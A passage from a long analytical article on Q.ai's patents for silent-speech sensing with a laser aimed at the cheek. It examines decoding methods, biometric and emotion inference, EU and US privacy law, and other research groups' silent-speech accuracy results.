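However, Gaddy and Klein found that a network trained only on audible speech did much worse on silent speech than one trained on both. They had their speaker say the same sentences aloud and silently, then stretched one recording in time to line it up with the other. Q.ai's sentence network wouldn't need this alignment because it is trained to produce text, not sound. It would still need recordings of silent speech with known words, which means asking the wearer to mouth sentences from a screen.

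The patent also proposes limiting the list of words. The device could start with a fixed list and gradually adapt it to which words the wearer uses and how often. This helps when two words move the skin in almost the same way, as "town" and "down" do. If the movement fits both equally well but the wearer says "down" nine times as often, the device should choose "down" with 90% confidence, though it would be wrong every time the wearer meant "town".

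Context can correct some of those mistakes. During a call, the device could transcribe the other person's speech and use it to rule out unlikely words. If a friend asks what time to meet, "ten" makes more sense than "den". This method doesn't help with a message that starts a conversation, or with an answer that the question doesn't narrow down, such as a name or a door number.

*Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* turns all three ideas into dependent claims, including one for settings that reflect a user's speech disorder.

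Word lists and context help a decoder guess the words, but they don't improve the measurement of facial movement. A decoder that relies heavily on them could do very well on predictable replies and badly on a list of surnames, even with the same sensor and the same person.

### Several words at once

During a phone call, the device can't always wait to see whether the rest of the sentence shows which word the wearer meant, because the other person would hear silence in the meantime. The inventors propose blending the candidate words and playing them together.

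Their example is a wearer who mouths "justice". The network gives 50% to "justice", 30% to "practice" and 20% to "lattice". A voice synthesiser generates all three, the software stretches or squeezes them to the same length, and then it adds the sound waves in proportion to their probabilities:

blend = 0.5 × "justice" + 0.3 × "practice" + 0.2 × "lattice"

With "down" and "town", for example, the software would blend only the opening "d" and "t". The listener is meant to work out the right word once the sentence is complete, as people do when they mishear something.

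This might work for single sounds, since something between "d" and "t" can pass for either. Blending whole words is much less convincing. In the "justice" example, the sound wave for "practice" would be 60% as strong as the one for "justice", or only about 4 decibels quieter. Their similar endings might merge, but the listener would probably hear several people talking over one another at the start. The patent doesn't report any listening tests.

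Q.ai's 2025 filing, *Silent speech detection with audio feedback*, proposes playing the decoded words back through the earbud almost immediately. The wearer could then catch mistakes, and silent speech would feel more natural. Hearing the words might also bring the wearer's articulation closer to normal speech, which would help recognition.

The filing limits the delay to 100 milliseconds, with 25 preferred, because people tend to stumble when they hear their own voice about a fifth of a second late. To save time, the earbud plays a rough version of the sound, which is good enough for someone who already knows what they meant to say. The phone produces a better version for the person on the other end. Designs that move the heavier computing out of the sensing earbud would add some delay, because they require an extra wireless transmission each way.

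A delay of 25 milliseconds is shorter than one frame in the earlier method. The bidirectional layers are a bigger obstacle, because they can't finish processing until the wearer finishes speaking. A device this fast would need a network that processes the signal only forwards in time, or one that works on very short segments. The filing specifies only a trained neural network.

The filing also doesn't define when the delay starts. If it starts when the wearer begins a word, the earbud has to play the first sound without using the rest of the word or sentence to identify it. If it starts when the word ends, 25 milliseconds is much easier to achieve, but the wearer hears the beginning of every word a few hundred milliseconds late, which is about the delay that makes people stumble. The filing gives no measured delay, so it isn't clear which starting point Q.ai had in mind or whether it had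 achieved 25 milliseconds from either.

Translation has a similar problem. *Facial movements wake up wearable* suggests that the device could decode a word before the wearer says it aloud, then play a translation at the moment the original would have been spoken. The early signs of a word might give the device a fraction of a second. But languages order words differently, and an interpreter working from German often has to wait for a verb at the end of the sentence.

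### Cleaning up an audible voice

Apple's description of Q.ai mentioned whispers and difficult surroundings, and the patents cover both. *Facial movements wake up wearable* proposes using the decoded speech to remove background noise from phone calls. It also lists noisy sound among the signals that could feed the speech synthesiser. A decoder could help with whispers by combining the microphone's weak signal with the movements of the skin.

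Q.ai also obtained a separate patent on this subject in January 2025, number 12,205,595, which Trea lists as *Wearable for suppressing sound other than a wearer's voice*. In the method Q.ai's inventors describe, the software uses the skin signal to detect when the wearer is speaking, matches that timing to the sound from the microphone, and keeps only the wearer's voice. The skin signal can also switch the microphone on just before the wearer speaks and off during pauses.

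If the device can tell when the wearer is speaking, it can mute the microphone while only a colleague talks. When both talk at once, it has to separate two overlapping voices, so it also needs information about the sounds themselves. The sensor could supply the rhythm of the wearer's syllables and, at 500 images a second, usually the pitch of the voice too.

Other Israeli groups had tried both approaches. VocalZoom, an earlier startup, used a laser to measure voice vibrations in the skin. According to eeNews Europe's *Israeli startup picks up clean sound optically*, the company's sensor worked on the cheeks, the neck and behind the ears, and detected vibrations up to 1,500 hertz. That range covers the pitch of a voice and much of what distinguishes one vowel from another, but not the hiss of an "s". The system combined this noise-free signal with the sound from a microphone. Because it relied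 on vibrations from the voice, it would not have worked when someone mouthed words silently.

*Audio speech enhancement by computer vision analytics*, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's technology-transfer company, Yissum, describes a method that uses video of the speaker's face instead. The method's network combines the video with the noisy sound to produce a cleaner version, and it can also separate the voices of two people talking at once. Since lip movements alone can help to separate voices, Q.ai's sensor might help too, even at its lower speeds, if the cheek carries enough of the same information.

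Improving call audio is probably the easier use of the technology for Apple. The microphone has already picked up the words, and the skin signal only has to help separate them from the noise. If it fails, the listener hears a clipped syllable or some traffic, whereas a failure in silent speech can send the wrong message. People also wouldn't have to learn to mouth words. But Q.ai's patents include no sound-quality measurements, so they don't show whether a laser would improve calls more than better microphones and software would.

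## What else the patents would infer, and the law on it

The light that Q.ai's sensor collects from the cheek carries information about more than speech. Wexler's October 2024 application lists identity, emotion, heart rate, breathing rate and "any other biometric, emotion, or speech-related indicator". Its main classification code is for checking a user's identity with biometric data, and the codes for speech recognition are listed further down.

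### Recognising the wearer

Two people who say the same word move their faces slightly differently, because their muscles and habits of speech differ. Q.ai's inventors propose using these differences to identify users. A new user says or mouths a word, perhaps a password, while the laser lights the cheek, and the device stores the signal. When someone later asks for access, the device compares a new signal with the stored one and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. Patent Leaderboard's *Aviad Maizels* lists patent number 12,216,749, on identifying a user from skin movements, as granted on 4 February 2025.

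The inventors write that the chance of misidentifying someone may be less than one in 10,000, 100,000 or a million, depending on the implementation. Figures that far apart look like design goals rather than measured rates, which would normally be reported with the number of people and attempts tested.

In *Behaviors speak more*, another group applies the same idea with a different sensor. Its system, mmFaceID, uses millimetre-wave radio to follow small movements of the facial muscles while a person reads words. The argument for using movement is that attackers have fooled ordinary face recognition, which can fail to tell a live face from a copy. A moving face is harder to imitate, but it also varies more. A dental anaesthetic would change how someone says a password, and wearing the clip slightly lower than the day before would change the signal even if the face moved in exactly the same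 way.

Maizels, Wexler and Barliya (2024), in *Using pattern analysis to provide continuous authentication*, patented a method that keeps checking a user's identity throughout an electronic transaction, not just at login. The device links two successive stretches of skin signal to the same person. If a third stretch doesn't match, the device takes some action, for example ending a banking session.

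Frequent checks give the device more chances to be wrong. Suppose that each check rejects the real wearer once in 1,000 tries, that the errors are independent, and that the device checks once a second. Over ten minutes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

The device could wait for several failures in a row before acting, but that would give an impostor more time. The patent's abstract doesn't give an error rate or say how often the device would check.

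A related patent application describes sending skin-derived data alongside a call or message. The recipient could keep checking that the words came from the supposed speaker, which might help expose a cloned voice. The US patent office rejected the application on 14 January 2026, about two weeks before Apple confirmed the purchase. Prosecution Insights' *Using facial micromovements to verify communications authenticity* reproduces the rejection. The examiner found the claims obvious in light of earlier work. An application by Bakish, of the laser-microphone startup VocalZoom, already covered sensing vibrations of the facial skin and using them to authenticate a speaker. Another, by Holzrichter, described a laser sensor that picks up skin vibrations before the sound leaves the mouth.

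This was the seventh rejection in two years, but it was non-final, so Q.ai could still amend its claims. The dispute was about novelty, not about whether the method could reliably tell a real speaker from an impostor.

### Before the first sound

Patent 12,340,808, from June 2025, covers starting an action when the device detects an intention to speak. The signal is again the movement of facial skin. According to Q.ai's inventors, facial muscles may involuntarily begin to prepare between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds before the voice starts. At 100 images a second, the sensor would capture 10 to 50 images in that time. This could be enough to switch on a microphone, but identifying the coming word is harder because many words begin with the same movement. Q.ai nevertheless has two patents called "Interpreting words prior to vocalization", both from late 2024.

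*Facial movements wake up wearable* describes this as "measuring the amount of neural activity", but the sensor in its main design measures skin movement. Someone who opens their mouth to speak in a meeting and then decides not to could therefore wake the device. The patent reports no test of the method.

Brain researchers look for the intention to speak at an earlier stage. In *A neural marker of speech intention*, Kidwai, Brumberg and Marsh (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to look for changes in a signal called the contingent negative variation in 18 people before they spoke. The task had three versions, in which participants learned the word first, the instruction to speak first, or both together. This kind of signal is closer to what most people mean by an intention, and a sensor aimed at the cheek cannot record it directly.

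### Pulse, breathing and emotion

Heart rate is the most credible of the extra measurements. Each beat sends a pulse of blood through the face, and speckle had been shown to detect such signs before Q.ai used it for speech. The main claims of the European patent by Maizels and colleagues don't cover these signs.

Even in idle mode, Q.ai's sensor takes 20 images a second, which is in principle fast enough to track both heartbeat and breathing. A resting heart beats roughly 60 to 100 times a minute, or 1 to 1.7 times a second, and breathing is several times slower. Ten seconds of signal would be enough to tell 60 beats a minute from 66. So a device that was only waiting for its wearer to speak could collect health data all day. But the jaw and lips also move a few times a second, so speech would interfere with measuring the pulse. Wexler's abstract gives no measurements of heart rate or breathing.

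Detecting emotion is different because the device would have to measure a movement and then infer a feeling from it. The measurement is plausible, since a smile moves the cheek a great deal, but scientists have long disputed the inference. HTX, a science and technology agency of Singapore's government, says every felt emotion produces at least one characteristic muscle movement, if only for a split second, however hard the person tries to hide it. Huanyu Cheng, who led the work behind Penn State's *High-tech sticker can identify real human emotions*, disagrees and says relying on facial expressions alone can mislead. Cheng's team built a skin patch that also measures signals such as heart rate and skin temperature.

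Even if HTX were right, a device would need the reverse to be true as well, because it starts from the movement. People scowl when they concentrate or look into the sun. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research and found that people scowl in only about 30% of cases when they are angry. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time and also scowls during 5% of the time when they are not. The chance that a scowl means anger is then

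(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 24%

On those assumptions, a device that detected every scowl perfectly would still be wrong about anger three times out of four, and a more precise laser wouldn't help. Context or the wearer's pulse might help, although the wearer's heart may be racing only because they just climbed the stairs. A sensor on the cheek would also miss several of the signs HTX lists, including raised eyebrows and widened eyes.

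Q.ai's inventors nevertheless propose using brief facial expressions to infer the wearer's unspoken reactions to what they are watching. They also propose changing how software presents a message based on how engaged the wearer seems. These uses depend on the weakest inference in the filings, and they would be worth a lot to advertisers.

### What European law would allow

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data covers physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. Unlike the definition in EU data protection law, it doesn't require that the data can identify anyone. Signals from facial skin would probably count as biometric data under the Act.

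Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre couldn't use Q.ai's method to monitor its staff's mood, for example. The Act's recitals support the sceptics in the scientific dispute, citing the limited reliability of such systems and the variation in how people express emotion. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

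The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A postponement of that length would let Apple launch a device in 2027 before they took effect. The proposal kept the 2 August 2026 date for a separate duty, which requires professional users to tell people when they are using emotion recognition on them.

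The definition includes the word "intentions", so read literally it covers a device that infers from someone's cheek that they are about to speak. That would make even an ordinary wake-up function high-risk. A court might well read the definition more narrowly, because the recital that explains it gives only feelings, such as happiness and shame, as examples. The ban itself mentions only emotions.

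The rules on biometric categorisation matter less here. They ban systems that use biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and Q.ai's filings concentrate on other things. Sorting people by other sensitive or protected characteristics is high-risk. Q.ai's proposed settings for speech disorders would hardly count as such sorting if the wearer chose them from a menu, but software that diagnosed the disorder itself would come closer. The Act also exempts categorisation that is only a necessary technical part of another service. As for recognising the wearer, its high-risk list excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

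Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the rules for this data depend on how it is used. Article 9 restricts the use of biometric data to identify a particular person, and companies usually comply by getting explicit consent. If the device only turns skin movement into text, the signal is still personal data, but this restriction probably doesn't apply. It would apply if the same signal were used as a password. Article 9 can also cover heart rate, as health data, if it reveals something about the wearer's health. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed exempting identity checks in which the biometric data, or the means of using it, stays under the person's sole control. That would favour matching on the device.

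### Face geometry and neural data in American law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release before collecting a biometric identifier. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if reckless or intentional. But the act covers only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Q.ai's worked example reduces a spot on the cheek to a changing brightness value, which isn't obviously a scan of the face's geometry. A claimant could reply that a signal from six places on the face serves the same purpose as such a scan when it is used to recognise the person.

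Where the data is stored may matter more. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple neither possessed nor collected the fingerprint and face data that customers kept on their own devices. The same reasoning should protect a company whose earbuds store the wearer's signature on the wearer's phone, but it would help much less if the company copied the signals to its own servers.

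Colorado and California have added neural data to their general privacy laws. Colorado's definition, in force since August 2024, covers information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's "central or peripheral nervous systems". California's, in force since January 2025, is similar but excludes information inferred from "nonneural information". Colorado requires companies to get consent before using sensitive data, while California gives people a right to limit its use.

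Q.ai's own wording is the best argument for treating its signals as neural data. *Facial movements wake up wearable* calls the invention part of "a system for sensing neural activity" and describes dictating an email as a "nerve-to-text application". A lawyer suing under the Colorado law would quote both phrases. The facial nerve is part of the peripheral nervous system, and its signals make the facial muscles contract.

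But the sensor measures only the last step in a sequence: a nerve fires, a muscle contracts, the skin moves, and the reflected light changes. If measuring movement counted as measuring nerve activity, a keyboard would also collect neural data, because nerves control fingers too. The same passage of the patent describes reading out what is left of "muscular activation", which fits the device better than the reference to neural activity does.

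In California the exclusion probably applies, since skin movement is non-neural information and any conclusion about nerves would be inferred from it. Colorado's law has no such exclusion, so the answer there is less certain. However, it treats neural data as a kind of "biological data", which it limits to data used for identification. A device that only transcribed words might fall outside the law for that reason alone, while one that also recognised its wearer would be less likely to. California's law would cover the second device anyway, because it treats biometric information used to identify someone as sensitive.

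The answer could depend on the sensor. The EMG electrodes in Q.ai's glasses design measure one step closer to the nerve. An EEG headset like the one Kidwai and colleagues used clearly measures the nervous system. An optical sensor could qualify too, since some researchers are trying to detect brain activity with laser speckle without touching the head.

### Privacy from bystanders and from the company

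Silent input has a privacy benefit, because people could dictate a message about their health on a train, or give a card number in an open-plan office, without being overheard. Privacy Guides, a site usually wary of new sensors, thought it could be useful in loud public places and for people who live with family or roommates. The sensor also faces the wearer, so unlike a microphone it doesn't pick up other people's conversations. An assistant that recognised the wearer could also refuse to read private messages to someone who had borrowed the earbuds.

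Privacy Guides was more worried about the emotion claim, though it noted that cameras can already attempt this. It was also unsure whether the processing would happen locally or in the cloud, but expected Apple to keep it on the device, as it does with Face ID. *Facial movements wake up wearable* says the device may do all the processing itself.

However, the patent's main example includes a server that receives training data "collected from sensing devices 20 in the field". The data may include both silent and spoken words, and the server uses it to improve the network for each wearer. Processing everyday speech locally wouldn't prevent these uploads, because they serve a different purpose. Stored signals could also become more revealing over time, since a later network might decode a mumbled sentence that today's can't.

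Words the wearer never meant to send are a harder problem. MIT Media Lab's *Frequently asked questions* about AlterEgo, a headset that reads silent speech with electrodes, answers the worry about mind reading by calling silent speech "a conscious effort to say a word". That is a reasonable defence of a device that responds only to deliberate speech, but Q.ai's patent states that articulation can occur when someone merely thinks of spoken words with their mouth closed, producing tiny movements of the skin. If that's true and the sensor can read those movements, a person rehearsing an angry reply in their head could produce a signal without deciding to say anything.

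Q.ai's inventors describe a possible safeguard, which is to ignore any movement below a set intensity. A higher threshold would catch fewer stray words but force people to mouth words more visibly. The company that sets the threshold could also change it with a software update.

A button would be safer than a sensor that detects the start of speech. For text messages, the device could also show or play back the words and wait for approval. Neither measure would help much during a phone call, when the device is already on and can't wait for approval.

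## What experiments by other groups have achieved

Q.ai never published a trial of its sensor, so the closest evidence comes from groups that tried to read silent speech with other equipment. They used light, ultrasound, electrodes, motion sensors and radio waves. Some of their results sound impressive, but most groups tested fewer than 20 people, often with a short list of possible words or sentences.

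### Light

The closest published experiment with laser speckle tested imagined words rather than mouthed ones. In *Remote optical decoding of inner speech in Broca's area*, Segal, Bar and colleagues (2026) shone a green laser at the scalp above Broca's area, a part of the brain that helps plan speech. Ten volunteers thought "yes" or "no" without moving while a camera recorded the speckle at 1,000 images a second. After one minute of examples of each word from a new person, the software told the two words apart 95.7% of the time from 40 milliseconds of video.

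The control experiment casts doubt on that result. The researchers also aimed the laser at the forehead, where they expected no useful signal, and took the low accuracy there as evidence that the signal in the main experiment came from the brain. But they also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 when the software ranks every "yes" above every "no", 0.5 when it is guessing, and 0 when it gets the order exactly backwards. On the forehead, the AUC was 0.10 or lower for six of the ten volunteers and 1.00 for a seventh, so the recordings separated the two words almost perfectly in seven people, with the labels swapped in six of them.

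The laser may have picked up something else that differed between the "yes" and "no" recordings, such as the pulse, a shift in the equipment or tension in the facial muscles. Muscle tension would be relevant to Q.ai, whose patent describes tiny skin movements when someone only thinks of words. But even a valid result of this kind would fall far short of recognizing mouthed sentences from the movement of a cheek.

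The Brighter Side of News' *New wearable uses light and AI* describes another optical device, which tracks silent throat movements and turns them into audible speech. Its developers tested it with a restricted vocabulary on a limited number of people. Laser speckle is unusual in this field. The 2026 review by Xu and colleagues has a table of 12 kinds of silent-speech sensor that doesn't include it.

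### Ultrasound

An earbud can detect silent speech without a view of the face, because the ear canal changes shape slightly as the jaw moves. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Hidden-in-the-Ear Private Key*, tested this with ordinary noise-cancelling earbuds. The earbud plays a signal between 17.5 and 23 kilohertz, which most adults can't hear, and its inner microphone records the echo along with any faint whisper. Eleven people spelled out 50 common words. The researchers treated their speech as whispering, because they had found that most people make a slight sound when they try to speak silently.

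The researchers trained the software on each person's own recordings, then tested it on a separate session, for which the person had put the earbuds in again. It recognised 67.3% of the words on average. Eight people had a combined accuracy of 90.25%, while the other three were below 10%. The researchers suspect that unclear articulation and differences in how the earbuds sat caused the low scores.

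A product that failed for three in 11 buyers would be hard to sell, but the experiment included too few people to estimate the real failure rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to about 60%.

Earlier ultrasonic earbuds had similar accuracy on small vocabularies. EarCommand recognised 32 silently spoken words with 89.9% accuracy across 12 people, according to Dong and colleagues. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 89.3% for ReHEarSSE on 100 words that were missing from its training data. ReHEarSSE can recognise new words because users spell them silently and the system has learned the letters. Spelling is slow, however, so it is poorly suited to dictating long messages.

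EchoSpeech, which Cornell University researchers presented in 2023, is the closest of these systems to Q.ai's idea. Small speakers on a glasses frame send ultrasound across the face, microphones on the frame pick up the echoes, and software works out the words from how the cheek skin deforms. In a test with 12 people, it recognised 31 commands with about 95% accuracy. This is direct evidence that the movement of cheek skin carries enough information to tell a few dozen commands apart.

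*Silent speech with ultrasound* (Casecnikovs, Abdullin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that films the tongue with an ultrasound probe held under the chin. The team works at Aleph, which shares its name with Q.ai's Israeli investor. With only 50 hours of training data, the system reached a word error rate of 15.6% on open-vocabulary speech. The team also reports that friends could use it straight away if they had an American accent. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a system trained on tongue images may work well for new users.

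### Electrodes

The most careful test of everyday reuse is *AESSI* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the review. Twenty electrodes around the ears picked up a mixture of muscle and brain activity while 24 Mandarin speakers silently articulated 25 short sentences, such as "I need to go to the restroom", across 44 sessions. Each sentence had six Chinese characters, so the system couldn't identify one by its length alone.

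For the main test, the researchers set aside the last session from each of the six people who had recorded at least three. The system had to recognise sentences from a day it had not been trained on, after someone had taken the electrodes off and put them back on. It was right 92.24% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. The best of six existing methods, adapted to the same task, scored 41.67%.

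Five of the six people returned at least three weeks later for a live test. Each sentence was chosen at random, and the system identified 245 out of 250 correctly, or 98%. It needed no new examples that day, although fitting and checking the electrodes took more than five minutes. But each person had already recorded every sentence at least 30 times. They also pressed the space bar to start each three-second recording, so the system never had to detect when they were speaking.

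Over several years, researchers have used electrode recordings released by Gaddy and Klein to improve open-vocabulary recognition of silent speech. Gaddy and Klein's first system, in 2020, had a word error rate of 68%, far too high for dictation. They lowered it to about 42% in 2021, and Gaddy later reached about 29%. Benster and colleagues at Stanford then trained a network to map electrode signals and ordinary audio to a shared representation, so that it could also learn from plentiful recordings of normal speech. They also used a large language model to choose between candidate transcripts.

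Stanford gives the resulting word error rate as 12.2% for silent speech, more than three times the 3.7% rate when the electrodes measured audible speech. A company that tested its sensor on people talking aloud would therefore get a much lower error rate than its customers would get when mouthing words. All the silent recordings in this benchmark come from one man, so they can't show how well the method would work for anyone else.

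### Motion and vibration

ETH Zurich announced the newest of these devices, InvisiSpeech, on 26 November 2026. The News International's *Scientists invent James Bond-style gadget* (2026) describes it as a 3D-printed clip that sits between a back molar and the cheek. The clip picks up vibrations from mouthed words, according to Kardoudi's *Tiny tooth clip lets you talk to AI without saying a word* (2026). Users form the words with the tongue while keeping their lips still, according to News.at's *Neues Gerät soll Zungenbewegungen in KI-Befehle verwandeln* (2026). If that works reliably, nobody nearby would notice that the wearer was speaking.

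Borja (2026), in *3D-printed molar clip turns silent mouth movements into AI prompts*, reports an accuracy of 91.54% using Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. That figure means little without the vocabulary and the number of people tested. The clip has an advantage over a sensor outside the face because it sits right beside the tongue, but people have to wear it in their mouth.

In *NasoVoce*, Rekimoto, Nishimura and Yang (2026) worked on recognizing whispers, which Apple mentioned in its description of Q.ai. They built a microphone and a vibration sensor into the nose pad of a pair of glasses. To train the software, 45 people each read English text for about 2.3 hours. Four other people each provided 200 sentences to test it. When the noise was at least as loud as the voice, the software recognized speech better with both sensors than with the microphone alone. Whispers were still difficult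 to recognize in noisy places because they make the nose vibrate very little.

The researchers also tried Apple's AirPods Pro 2 on a train, using Voice Isolation, a feature that suppresses background sound. Voice Isolation worked well for normal speech but almost completely removed whispers, presumably because the software treated them as noise. This was a demonstration without measurements, but it points to a weakness in Apple's current earbuds that a second sensor could help fix.

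Most other motion sensors track the jaw or the face. Srivastava, Winters and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Wearables*, combined a motion sensor near the ear with electrodes and recognised 12 commands with 94.2% accuracy in nine people. Their system could adapt to new users with five samples. *Silent Speech Sentence Recognition with Six-Axis Accelerometers using Conformer and CTC Algorithm* (2025) reports 97.17% accuracy for whole sentences with sensors on the face, but its data came from only four people.

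In *Unvoiced*, Srivastava, Khanna and colleagues (2024) added a language model to an ear-worn jaw sensor and tested 19 people on four tasks. The word error rate was below 9% for more than 90% of the phrases. Users completed over 94% of the tasks, and over 90% in noisy conditions. Task completion is a useful measure for a voice assistant because the assistant can set the right alarm even if it misrecognizes a word such as "please".

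### Radio waves

Wi-Fi can also detect lip movements. *Lip-Siri* (Tian, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a small tag placed within 50 cm of the user, who doesn't have to wear a device. The tag reflects a Wi-Fi signal at a slightly different frequency, which helps a receiver separate mouth movements from other movements in the room.

Fifteen volunteers mouthed 340 sentences from a conversation handbook. The word error rate was 36.87%, compared with 32.3% for a camera-based lip-reading system on video of the same volunteers. For three people whose data the researchers excluded from training, the rate was between 36.3% and 39.6%, hardly worse than for the others.

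Tian and colleagues call this open-sentence recognition because the system builds sentences out of word fragments, but the test was less open than the term suggests. The vocabulary was considerably smaller than the 3,398 words they count, because that total comes to ten per sentence and must include repeats such as "the". Every volunteer mouthed each sentence at least twice, which accounts for at least 10,200 of the 11,700 recordings. The researchers picked 20% of the recordings at random for testing, so most test sentences must also have appeared in the training data. The new users may have done well partly because the system had already been trained on those sentences.

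The researchers also report that the system got 85.61% of words right. That is hard to reconcile with the word error rate unless the system added about 22 extra words for every 100 spoken, so they probably calculated the two figures in different ways.

Lip-Siri's accuracy rose to 92% in a test with two volunteers when it used a lexicon of 100 command words. The researchers then compared it with Siri on an iPhone while playing background noise at 50 decibels. Siri's accuracy fell from 98% to 31%, while Lip-Siri's stayed at 90.5%. Siri's drop is surprisingly large for that volume, but a sensor that doesn't rely on sound will have an advantage in a noisy room.

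Radar has given lower error rates on fixed lists. Tian and colleagues' comparison table includes mSilent, a radar system with a word error rate of 9.5% on 1,000 set sentences. Its hardware is more expensive, and it can't recognise sentences outside the list.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

| Sensor | People tested | Task | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser on the scalp | 10 | Thinking "yes" or "no" | New users, after two minutes of calibration | 95.7% correct |
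| Ultrasonic earbud with whispers | 11 | 50 spelled words | Known users, earbuds put in again | 67.3% correct |
| Electrodes around the ears | 6 | 25 sentences | Known users, later day | 92.2% correct |
| Electrodes around the ears | 6 | 25 sentences | New users | 68.4% correct |
| Wi-Fi | 3 | Sentences built from a word list | New users | 36.3–39.6% word error rate |

The laser has the highest score in the table, but it had by far the easiest task. One way to compare tasks is by how much information a perfect answer contains. A choice between two equally likely words carries one bit, and a choice among 25 equally likely sentences carries log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. A 12-word message drawn from 1,000 equally likely words carries about 120 bits. Real sentences are more predictable, so they carry less information, but dictation is still a much bigger task than picking a command.

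Calibration makes almost as much difference. In the experiment with electrodes around the ears, the system was 68.4% accurate for someone whose recordings were not in its training data. Adding one session from that person raised accuracy to 73.6%, and adding a second raised it to 88.6%. Each session took about 40 minutes. The second session probably helped so much because it was recorded on another day, so the system could learn which parts of the signal change between wearings. Other people's data mattered too, since training on one session from the wearer alone gave only 13.3% accuracy.

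A company could quote any of those figures for the same hardware and the same 25 sentences, depending on how much work it expected customers to do.

Accuracy can also fall when people take the device off and put it on again. Many experiments train and test on parts of the same session, while the electrodes or earbuds stay in place. The skin, the room and the person's habits of speech also stay much the same, so the test examples resemble the training examples in ways unrelated to the words. Xu, Dong and colleagues point out that this can inflate accuracy. They cite SilentWear, a neckband with electrodes, whose accuracy fell substantially when people put it on again on another day. New examples from that day improved its accuracy. Another ear-electrode system needed 640 labelled examples from each healthy user on the day of the test before it could recognise 64 words.

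Silent-speech devices can become less accurate over time, even if they never touch the wearer. Lip-Siri's word error rate rose by 5.6 percentage points over two months, and faster after that. When one volunteer in the scalp experiment returned after a month, accuracy on one-second recordings fell from 98.5% to 87.1%, even though the researchers had readjusted the software with a second of data per word.

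### What a 10% error rate does to a message

A word error rate of 10% sounds low, but errors add up over a message. Suppose each word has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. A 12-word message then contains 1.2 errors on average, and the chance that all 12 words are right is

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

So nearly three messages in four would need a correction. About 21% of messages would be error-free at the Stanford decoder's error rate of 12.2%, about 13% at the tongue ultrasound's 15.6%, and about 0.4% at Lip-Siri's 36.87%. The error rate would have to be below 0.9% for nine messages in ten to be correct.

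The real share of perfect messages would be somewhat higher, because errors tend to cluster, so one sentence may contain four wrong words and the next none. Xu and colleagues conclude in their review that silent speech is approaching a usable error rate for the first time. That seems fair for talking to an AI assistant, which can often work out the meaning of a slightly garbled request, but less so for messages that another person will read.

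A single wrong word can also reverse a message. If the device writes "can" instead of "can't" in "The doctor says I can't take the tablets with food after all", the error rate is only 8.3%.

### Words that look the same

"Can" and "can't" are hard for almost any silent-speech sensor to tell apart. In American English, the two words usually have much the same vowel, and the tongue is already in position for the "t" when it makes the "n". Many speakers also never release the "t", so the face moves in almost the same way for both words.

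Casecnikovs and colleagues estimate that an observer can tell apart 10 to 14 lip shapes, for about 40 English speech sounds. Tongue positions fall into around 34 distinguishable classes. Ultrasound can detect even the slight difference in the position of the tongue root between "t" and "d", but a sensor aimed at the cheek is unlikely to pick up such a small difference so far back in the mouth.

Tian and colleagues asked two volunteers to mouth 48 individual speech sounds in front of the Wi-Fi sensor. Vowels gave strong signals because they open the mouth and change its shape. Some consonants, including "m" and the "ng" in "sing", barely registered. The signals for "s" and "z" overlapped almost completely. Speed helped distinguish some other sounds. The vowels in "calm" and "cup" produced similar signals, but the mouth moved faster for "cup". A sensor that takes hundreds of readings a second,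 like the one in Q.ai's worked example, should be able to detect such differences.

A language model can settle many of the remaining cases. In simplified form, the system looks for the sentence with the highest value of

P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first part measures how well the sentence fits the movements, and the second measures how likely someone is to say it. "I'd like a bat on the back" and "I'd like a pat on the back" fit the movements about equally well, so the second part determines which one is chosen. Unvoiced depends heavily on this step because, as Rekimoto and colleagues point out, its sensor can't distinguish words with similar jaw movements.

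The method fails when both sentences are plausible. With the tablets, the device would write whichever of "can" and "can't" the language model assigns the higher probability.

A language model also makes mistakes harder to notice. An older system might have produced "I can dake the dablets", an obvious error, but when a modern one makes a mistake, it produces a fluent sentence that the user never said. A large model allowed to rewrite the whole sentence can even invent words to turn a poor signal into fluent text.

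The device could limit the damage from errors by prompting the user to choose when its two best candidates have similar probabilities. For commands, it could prompt only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money. But frequent prompts would cancel much of the speed advantage over typing, and no prompt would appear if the language model gave the wrong sentence a much higher probability than any other.

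### What this means for a laser beside the cheek

Silent commands look achievable with Q.ai's method. EchoSpeech recognised 31 of them by using ultrasound from a glasses frame to detect the deformation of cheek skin, and a laser should be at least as sensitive to small movements. Skipping a song, answering a call or choosing a short reply would require no more than several other groups have already achieved in the laboratory.

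The evidence for dictation is weaker. The two best open-vocabulary results come from a probe that films the tongue and from electrodes, some of which sit under the chin and on the throat. Q.ai's sensor measures neither directly. However, a large dataset can make up for some of what a sensor misses. Casecnikovs and colleagues cite a lip-reading system that was trained on a million hours of data and had a word error rate of 12.5%, better than their own system's. If Q.ai really collected several thousand hours, it had far more than the 50 hours used for the tongue system but far less than a million.

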